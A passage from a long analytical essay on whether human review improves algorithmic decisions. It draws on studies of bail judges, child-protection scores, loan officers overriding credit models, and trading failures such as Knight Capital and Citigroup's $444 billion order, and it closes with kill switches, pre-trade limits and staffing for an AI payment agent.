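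Removing the officer is still not a good solution, because someone has to answer for the refusals. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to giving operators responsibility without matching control. At the bank, the manager who requires officers to review forty files a day should therefore answer for what the officers miss at that pace. Someone also needs clear authority to stop the model, and a promise that they will not be punished if the stop proves unnecessary.

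### When the rule beats the expert

The argument from psychology applies even to good systems, not just the bad ones that worry Green and Elish. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules in about twenty studies. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success in training and reoffending by released prisoners. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

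Meehl accepted that people should sometimes ignore a formula. For example, a formula might predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard that prediction. However, experts who are free to look for such exceptions may find too many of them.

Bail hearings offer a good modern test because judges must predict what defendants will do if released. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, researchers can't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Nor can they assume that these defendants would have acted like those who were released, since judges may have jailed them for good reasons that don't appear in the data.

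Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the court's random assignment of cases to judges. The more lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and those defendants' behaviour after release shows what jailing them would have achieved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

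In simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges were especially poor at dealing with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They put too much weight on the current charge, so a high-risk person accused of something minor often went free. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the trouble was inconsistency, because the model applies the judges' habits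 the same way every time.

These results do not justify removing judges from every case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan used the same data, with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Handing those mistaken decisions to a model clearly improved the results, but handing over every decision had ambiguous effects that depended on how one weighs jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

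Pairing people with AI doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both. Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance on decision tasks and gained on creative ones. They also did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, but gained when the human was better. This standard is strict, because a loan officer who improved with the model's help but still did worse than the model would count as a loss. Still, the results suggest that overrides may do more harm as models improve.

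Supporters of discretion can reply that accuracy is only one aim. A judge passing sentence may have to consider just punishment as well as risk, and an applicant may care about getting a hearing even if the answer is still no. This is a reasonable argument, but if the bail figures are even roughly right, judges' discretion was keeping many people in jail who posed little risk.

### Courts and child protection

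Giving professionals real scores has produced much smaller changes than the simulations suggest. The first randomised field trial of risk scores in court covered 1,891 cases. In a random share of them, the judge saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on nine factors, and followed them 70% of the time. The judge released people who reoffended, and was too harsh on people who would not have, at rates that did not differ significantly between cases with the tool and cases without it. The trial included only one judge, and another might have used the tool differently.

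One explanation is that the tool was not very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an analysis found its cash bail recommendations less accurate and unnecessarily harsh compared with decisions people made without it. The tool is also much simpler than the algorithm in the bail simulations. Across six pretrial tools, a measure of accuracy called the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who will reoffend and one who won't, such a tool would rank the first as riskier about two times in three.

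Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on the scores. In Virginia, the scores influenced sentencing less over time. This weakens the prediction that people always drift towards deferring to algorithms, at least for judges, who have high status and are used to deciding for themselves. But it does not show that judges have good reasons when they depart from the scores. Virginia's judges were more lenient towards young defendants than the algorithm recommended, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than it recommended. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

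In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some did better than the algorithm. They appeared to use relevant details that it lacked, and were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a detail that was also outside the model but predicted misconduct poorly.

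The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). The trial had a sample of 4,681 and took place in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams used it in at least 73% of decisions.

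Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores, but they made better choices about which ones to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and what the new report meant. The algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether a visit would help.

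Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They simulated this comparison because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that a score can improve human decisions, but weaker evidence that humans improve on the score. Unlike many reviewers, the teams also discussed each case together, understood what went into the score, and had information it didn't use.

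Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which score admissions officers saw. On average, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, so the officers evidently weren't rubber-stamping the scores. But because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether the officers were correcting the scores sensibly or barely using them.

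All of these tools gave scores or simple recommendations, but language models can also read documents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such models might draw on material like clinical reports, which would raise new questions about validity. A model that could read the plumber's medical letter would take away part of the officer's advantage. It could also write a persuasive explanation for a refusal, which might make a mistake harder to spot than a bare score of 580 does.

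### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful experiment would compare a model acting alone with the same model under human review, and vary the quality of the review. A bank could try this on small loans where the law allows automated decisions. It would randomly assign applications to the model alone, to officers who work as they do now, or to officers who have more time, are given the reasons behind each score, and must record their own view before seeing the score. The bank would also have to approve a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, to learn which of those applicants would repay.

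The bank could also plant a few known errors in the scores. If officers still missed most of them under the best conditions, Green's claim that people can't do the job would look right. If they caught the errors and their decisions beat the model's, poor design probably caused the earlier failures. If they caught the errors but overturned so many sound decisions that the bank did worse overall, that would support Meehl, and the bank could limit overrides to certain kinds of new fact or to officers with a good record. Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been artificially raised, so the planted errors would have to be rare.

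The bank's disciplinary records would be a better test of Elish's objection, because officers could improve the bank's decisions and still take unfair blame for the ones that go wrong. Officers who could not have seen a fault are serving as a crumple zone if they receive the same penalties as officers who ignored a clear warning.

Even a perfect trial of individual loans would reveal little about the power to stop the whole model, because the failures that call for it are rare and affect many customers at once. The bank would learn more by running unannounced drills and timing how quickly staff notice a fault and shut the model down.

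## Whether human overrides improve lending decisions

Lenders and researchers have already run parts of the loan trial proposed above. In some studies, people and a model decided separate sets of applications, and the model usually did better. In others, people saw the model's recommendation and could change it, and they often improved on it. Both findings can hold if officers step in mainly when they have information the model lacks.

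### How often an override must be right

Suppose the plumber's bank handles 10,000 applications a year and its officers override the model on 500 of them. Let p be the share of those overrides that are right. Each right override replaces a wrong decision with a correct one, and each wrong override does the reverse, so the number of correct decisions changes by

500p − 500(1 − p) = 500(2p − 1).

Loan officers would only have to be right in more than half of their overrides to improve on the model's decisions. If they override 500 decisions and 60% of the overrides are right, the bank makes 100 more correct decisions than the model would have made alone. If 40% are right, it makes 100 fewer.

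But this counts a lost customer as no worse than a default, and for most lenders a default costs much more. Take only the overrides that turn a refusal into an approval. If the bank gains G from a good loan and loses L from a default, its expected profit on each override is pG − (1 − p)L. That is positive only if

p > L / (L + G).

With the earlier figures for the plumber's loan, the break-even share is 9,000 / 10,500, or six in seven (about 86%). If 400 of the 500 borrowers whom the model rejected and the officers approved repay, the bank makes 300 more correct decisions than the model would have made alone. But it loses €300,000 overall, because it earns €600,000 on the good loans and loses €900,000 on the bad ones. If 450 repay, it gains €225,000.

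Counting the officers' time raises the break-even share slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%. At twelve minutes each, 10,000 files take 2,000 hours, which costs €80,000 at €40 an hour. Security for the loan makes a bigger difference. If the bank could repossess the van and limit its loss to €4,000, officers would need to be right only 73% of the time, before counting their wages.

An officer also needs more information to justify approving applicants who score further below the cut-off. If 80% of people with a score of 580 would repay, the officer has to pick out a group of them in which more than 86% would. Knowing about a broken wrist might be enough. If only half of the people with a lower score would repay, the officer would have to know a great deal more.

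### People against the model

The largest experiment was at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans. Human-underwritten loans had a profit rate of 26.4%, and the rate on software-underwritten loans was 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) higher. Borrowers with software-underwritten loans were 6.8% less likely to default, even though they paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

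The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The lender required a higher rate for risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so underwriters could win more business by approving risky borrowers for loans just under that threshold at a competitive rate. In that group, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years, and its profit advantage grew to 27.9%. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, noted that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed.

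In the version of the study that Jansen and colleagues published in 2025, underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse than the machine on riskier and more complex ones. Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to people's limited capacity for analysing complex problems. Indarte suggested another possibility, that complex loans are easier to manipulate. The cause matters to a bank because it can change how it pays its officers more easily than it can improve their analytical ability.

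There is separate evidence that loan officers weigh information poorly. Liu (2020) studied a small-business lender and had access to all the coded information its loan officers saw. A machine-learning model used this information substantially better than the officers, who paid attention to too little of it and overreacted to striking accounting figures.

Neither study tests overrides, because nobody in either one revised a machine's decision. The car-loan result is a good reason not to replace a sound model with underwriters on commission, but it cannot show whether those underwriters would have caught some of the model's mistakes. Indarte also asked whether algorithms would do as well where personal knowledge matters more, as in small-business lending. Researchers have since studied such a lender.

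### People added to the model

Suppliers often let business customers pay later, an arrangement known as trade credit. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that scores these customers with a neural network and recommends how much credit to give each one. The experiment covered 428 lenders with close to 500,000 customers. From December 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders could use an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended credit line.

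The lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the control group.

Almost all of this gain came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies with accounts, presumably because the model already had most of the useful information about them. Suppliers can know things about a small customer that are hard to record in a database. For example, one lender's notes include a customer's promise to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

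The slider made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders also grew by 68% more for lenders with the slider than for the control group, so these lenders may have accepted some risk to gain sales. That figure is suspiciously large for a change to a screen, and it covers each lender's whole business, so it cannot show that the risky customers placed the extra orders.

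The control group did not strictly follow the model either. Across the sample, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and its results cover only the first two months.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a more direct kind of override at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. The company let its AI decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which was too low to cover the riskiest borrowers' defaults. The AI now makes a recommendation based on more than 20,000 variables. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

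Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions, and would have earned an estimated 12,109 yuan if it had followed the AI. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The average gain is limited evidence that officers choose borrowers better than the AI, because much of the extra profit comes from lending more. Officers set credit limits 27% higher than the AI did, and the researchers assumed that under the AI's limits borrowers would have drawn proportionally less and defaulted just as often. For loans the AI refused, they assumed the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to other people at the average rate. The researchers put more weight on their findings about when officers help than on the average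 gain.

This lender also lost unusually little on bad loans. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company pursues late payers by contacting their relatives and business associates, so it nearly always recovers at least the sum it lent. In the formula above, a small L makes the break-even share low. A European bank that loses €9,000 on a bad van loan could not safely approve the same proportion of the applicants its model rejects.

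People may also improve a model's estimate of risk without having much information of their own. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for human checks after its algorithm had priced their loans. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that the checked ones paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' increases predicted defaults that the algorithm's rates had missed. Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But if the checks turned up new documents, the reviewers may simply have had information that the algorithm lacked. The result also does not show that the increases were the right size, and the researchers think that some of them reflected caution.

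### What officers know and what gets in the way

Chen and colleagues used the notes that officers wrote about each Chinese loan to look for the conditions in which overrides help. The table converts their main estimates into yuan of profit per 100 yuan lent. For comparison, the officers' average contribution was about 0.2 yuan.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
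|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.2 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
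| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.2 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.4 |

The explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow resembles the plumber's case. Loan officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, which suggests that favouritism outweighed anything they learned from the connection.

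The company had encouraged haste by showing each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Until July 2024, it also did not formally count loan quality when it evaluated officers. From then on, the default rate counted for half of the evaluation. Family support and business prospects became more useful guides, and shared origins did less harm. But officers who were tired or behind on approvals did even worse than before.

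Chen and colleagues treat loans to people with several lenders and requests for documents the AI had already read as signs that officers distrusted the algorithm. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". Distrust is a plausible explanation, but officers may also find borrowers with several debts hard to assess, and an officer who rereads a bank statement may just be careful. The estimates are correlations, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

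Loan officers can also have prejudices unrelated to their bonuses. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, found that the people approving loans on a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who repays.

### Seeing the model's reasons

In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, and their joint decisions were better than those of either alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had. They also varied whether evaluators could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation, to test whether this helps, since an officer who sees only a score of 580 has to guess where it might be wrong.

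In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small set of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, particularly when those reasons seemed to contradict each other, though it did not make them disagree much more often. The plumber's officer might notice, for example, that the model lists "unstable employment" as the main problem next to eleven years of tax returns from the same trade. The teams rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones, but evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

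A machine's explanations may be useful only if the loan officer has something to check them against. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1+1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had either a large amount of information or explanations, but not both. When they had both, defaults fell significantly compared with the machine alone, and the gap in how men and women were treated narrowed. The evaluators connected new details with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections helped them correct the machine's mistakes.

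Some explanations seem to make people more likely to follow an AI's advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study of lending decisions in which participants did not need lending experience. The measure of over-reliance on the AI averaged 62% without explanations and 71% when participants also saw the outcome that the AI predicted for the loan. Most of the increase came from cases where the AI advised against lending. The pilot was small and its evidence was weak, but the result is plausible, because a prediction that an applicant will default repeats the model's conclusion in a more alarming form and gives a loan officer nothing to check.

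People may also avoid explanations they would find inconvenient. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. Tying officers' pay to defaults reduced favouritism at the Chinese lender, but it could therefore also discourage officers from looking for bias in the model.

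### A banker's name on investment advice

With investment advice, the customer makes the final decision, so a human adviser can affect the outcome even without improving the advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. A machine-learning model produced advice on the loans, then bankers reviewed it and had the final say over what to advise. Their review changed the kind of advice customers received but did not lower its average quality.

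The researchers then gave customers in the bank's branches money to invest. After each customer made an initial choice, the researchers randomly gave them advice from the AI alone, advice from bankers working with the AI, or the same joint advice with no mention of the AI. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's advice alone, especially for risky investments, and ended up better off as a result. They followed the joint advice about as closely whether or not they knew an AI had taken part.

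A follow-up online experiment suggested that customers responded to the banker because they felt more trust, rather than because they thought the advice was better. That trust is useful when the advice is good, but a banker's approval could also make customers more willing to follow poor advice. The experiment supports having a person present the recommendation, but it provides little evidence that the person would correct mistakes in it.

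### The repayments nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. If a loan officer refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank's records do not show the mistake. After a few years, the bank can check the overrides that turned refusals into approvals, but not those that turned approvals into refusals.

An officer can therefore look better by refusing more people. Suppose five of an officer's 100 borrowers default, including two of the 20 riskiest. If the officer had refused those 20, the default rate would have fallen from 5% to under 4%. The bank would have avoided €18,000 in losses but given up €27,000 in profit from the other 18.

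The studies have this problem too. In the car-loan experiment, only about 7% of applications became loans, and the people and the machine chose different borrowers and charged them different rates. The comparison therefore shows whether the people or the machine earned more per loan, but not which turned away more good customers or made more money in total. Costello and colleagues could not observe refusals directly. In one check, they counted customers as refused if they disappeared from a lender's records, although some had probably just stopped ordering.

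Chinese privacy rules prevented the lender that Chen and colleagues studied from keeping data on rejected applicants. The researchers argue that this does not bias their comparison. The company told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves, so the missing applicants would be people whom both had turned down. The argument is reasonable for measuring the difference between the officers and the AI, but the data leave out anyone whom both wrongly refused.

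The model also lacks evidence about rejected applicants if the bank trained it only on people it had accepted. If the bank has always turned away tradespeople with gaps in their income, for example, the model has almost no evidence about whether they repay. An officer who lends to one of them gives the bank some evidence, but officers choose the borrowers who look promising, so the results will overstate how likely the rest of the group is to repay.

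If the bank assigns files to officers at random, it can compare strict officers with lenient ones, as researchers did with the bail judges. A credit register may also show how a refused applicant repaid another lender, though probably on different terms. Neither method gives much information about applicants whom everyone turns down.

The most reliable way to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to a random sample of them. If a bank lent €1,000 to each of 400 refused applicants and 70% repaid, it would lose €44,000, assuming a gain of €100 on each good loan and a loss of €600 on each default. The 120 who defaulted would be left with debt and damaged credit records, so the loans should be small and the bank should not pursue defaulters harshly.

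### A trial that would settle it

An officer might contribute facts that the model lacks or better judgement about those facts, and existing studies don't separate the two. A large lender could do so by adding a group to the trial proposed earlier, which compares the model alone with officers who can overrule it. Those officers would interview each applicant. In the added group, officers would conduct the same interviews and write up what they learned, but a model that could read their notes would make the decision.

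If the model with the notes did as well as the officers, the bank would need people to find out about broken wrists but not to decide how they should affect the loan. If the officers did better, their judgement would be worth paying for. If neither did better than the model without the notes, the interviews would waste money for that type of loan, though customers might still value them.

Among the officers who could overrule the model, the bank should also randomly vary whether they see the reasons for its decisions and whether their bonuses depend on the number of loans or on repayment. In each group, the bank would need to lend to a random sample of refused applicants. It should follow every loan to the end of its term, then compare the groups' total profit per application received, after subtracting the cost of the officers' time. It should count wrongful refusals separately, because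 much of the harm falls on the applicant.

The trial would have to be large. If 90% of borrowers repaid after 500 overrides, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, small enough to show that the officers had beaten the 86% break-even share. After 50 overrides it would be about 8 points, too wide to distinguish skill from luck. If officers override one application in twenty, a group would need around 10,000 applications to produce 500 overrides, and more if the bank wants to compare bonuses or screens within the group. The American car lender randomised 2 million applications, so a big lender could gather enough within a few years, but it would then have to wait for the last loans to be repaid or default.

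## Whether a person can stop a trading or payment system in time

People who supervise trading and payments may have only minutes or seconds to intervene, because software can commit a firm's money faster than anyone can read what it is doing. A loan officer, by contrast, can leave a difficult file until the next morning with little harm.

Official investigations into three market failures show roughly how long people take to notice a fault and stop it. The systems involved followed fixed rules that programmers had written, rather than using modern AI models, and in one case a person typed the mistake. The failures are still useful evidence about AI, because the time available for an override depends mostly on how fast a system can place orders, however it chooses them.

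### A pause of five seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by as much as 998.5 points, or about 9%.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), put much of the blame for the flash crash on a mutual fund's use of an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to account for 9% of trading volume and ignored the price. An algorithm with that target sells faster when volume rises, even if volume is rising because prices are collapsing. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the regulators had offered few convincing explanations, and experts have continued to disagree about the cause.

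There is less doubt about how the fall in the futures ended. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange company CME Group, told the US Senate that the price dropped a final 12.75 points, more than 1%, in roughly half a second at about 1:45:28 p.m. in Chicago. Nearly half of that drop took five thousandths of a second, as stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) went through. An automatic control at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds.

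The control paused the market automatically, without identifying the cause of the fall. People take around a quarter of a second just to react to a light, so half of that last drop would have been over before anyone could press a button.

According to CME Group (2010), the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which led to the rally. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, although CME Group has an interest in praising its own control and prices might have turned anyway. Many of the new orders presumably came from other programs, so the pause gave software as well as people time to respond. But it covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned, and some traded for a penny.

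### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no such pause on its own system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to forgotten code.

Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The software reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares had already traded, so Power Peg would keep trading after an order was complete. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

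From 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, and 212 customer orders activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen ran late, did not display the firm's limits, and could not block orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to its order system. By the end, Knight had a net position of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them. Together, these positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working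 $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost at once.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute the fault lasted. Some of the loss presumably came later, when Knight sold the shares, but as a rough guide, disconnecting the system after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $100 million.

Instead, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff could have done that without understanding the fault, as long as they knew they were allowed to.

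### An order for $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a person at Citigroup's London trading firm stopped a fault after almost fourteen minutes. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the events.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. One tool for preparing the order was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created an order for $444 billion.

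The trader did check the value. But a price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price, so the box the trader looked at showed −58,000,000. This was the expected figure apart from the minus sign. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

The order system had hard blocks, which stop an action, and soft blocks, which are warnings the user can dismiss. At 08:56 the system listed 711 hard and soft block warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The soft block on the order's total size should have been the most useful, but it could not show the total because the price data was missing. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor, adds that this warning was at the bottom of the list.

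The trader dismissed all the soft blocks together without scrolling down. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". All this took less than a minute. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the screen may have trained traders over time to click through its warnings.

The FCA's figures show what happened to the 349 share orders that made up the total:

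| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $255 billion that never reached the trading algorithm. The $7 billion was stopped partly by luck, because those orders failed due to missing data and holiday market closures.

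Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares, largely because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of the 284 alerts it received. People on that desk were calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. Software used by another team had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team did not email the covering desk until 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

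The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. It lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Citigroup and Knight needed only to use their existing controls more widely. Citigroup had had a hard block on the total value of an order in New York since 2013, and it would have cancelled the whole $444 billion. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

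### Controls for different speeds

An AI model might be harder to oversee than any of these systems, because nobody can read its rules line by line and retraining can change how it behaves. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, warns in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that small adjustments can add up to a material change in a model's output that the firm has never tested.

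A limit on order size works the same way whether the order comes from a typing error, forgotten code or an AI model. Older financial rules, not the EU AI Act, require these limits. The main EU requirements for trading firms are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. In the United States, the SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with access to the markets.

| Control | When it acts | EU rules | US market-access rule |
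|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Before an order leaves the firm | Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages, and repeated runs of a strategy | Brokers need controls designed to prevent duplicate orders and orders beyond set price, size, credit or capital limits |
| Hard and soft blocks | Before an order leaves the firm | Hard blocks are mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks | Controls must be designed to prevent the orders listed above, but the rule does not use these terms |
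| Kill function | After a person or program triggers it | Firms must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | The rule has no explicit kill switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its system |
| Exchange circuit breaker | After prices move too far or too fast | Trading venues must have mechanisms to manage volatility | Separate rules cover exchanges |

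Of these controls, only pre-trade limits can prevent the first bad order. Before deploying an algorithm, EU firms must also limit its positions and the number of instruments and trading venues it uses. US brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that year, but it mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

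ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader can override it or avoid it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A firm may send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the details. That would be better than a single click, but it might not have helped at Citigroup, where the trader believed that 58 million was correct and could have typed it into the wrong box twice. Asking the trader for the total in dollars would have been a better test.

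A kill function is slower, because someone usually has to notice a problem and decide to act. The EU rules require monitoring systems to produce alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, and losses would have kept rising while someone read the alert. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others.

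Circuit breakers protect the market more than the firm that made the mistake. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any stock that moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Exchanges later replaced these halts with moving price bands. CME Group now also pauses its US share-index futures for two minutes if they move by more than 3.5% within an hour overnight, according to its *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

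But a firm can lose a lot of money without moving prices that far. Knight traded by mistake in 154 stocks, and the SEC linked its trades to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of them. EU trading venues must therefore also have a policy requiring members to operate their own kill functions, under the rule reproduced in the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*.

### Approving 20,000 payments a day

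A bank that uses an AI agent for payments could avoid the race to stop it by having a person approve each payment. In an invented example, the agent prepares 20,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The number of reviewers is

payments to review × minutes per payment ÷ minutes each reviewer has.

Reviewing every payment would take 40,000 minutes a day, or about 667 hours. If each reviewer spent six hours a day on reviews, the bank would need 112 reviewers. If they worked eight hours without breaks, it would still need 84. At €40 an hour, the reviews would cost about €26,700 a day, or €1.33 per payment. If two people had to authorise each payment separately, the bank would need twice as many reviewer hours.

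A value threshold like the one the Financial Stability Board suggests can greatly reduce the number, depending on how many payments are large. The shares below are also invented.

| A person approves | Share of payments | Payments to review each day | Reviewers at six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 100% | 20,000 | 112 |
| Payments above €1,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 23 |
| Payments above €10,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 6 |
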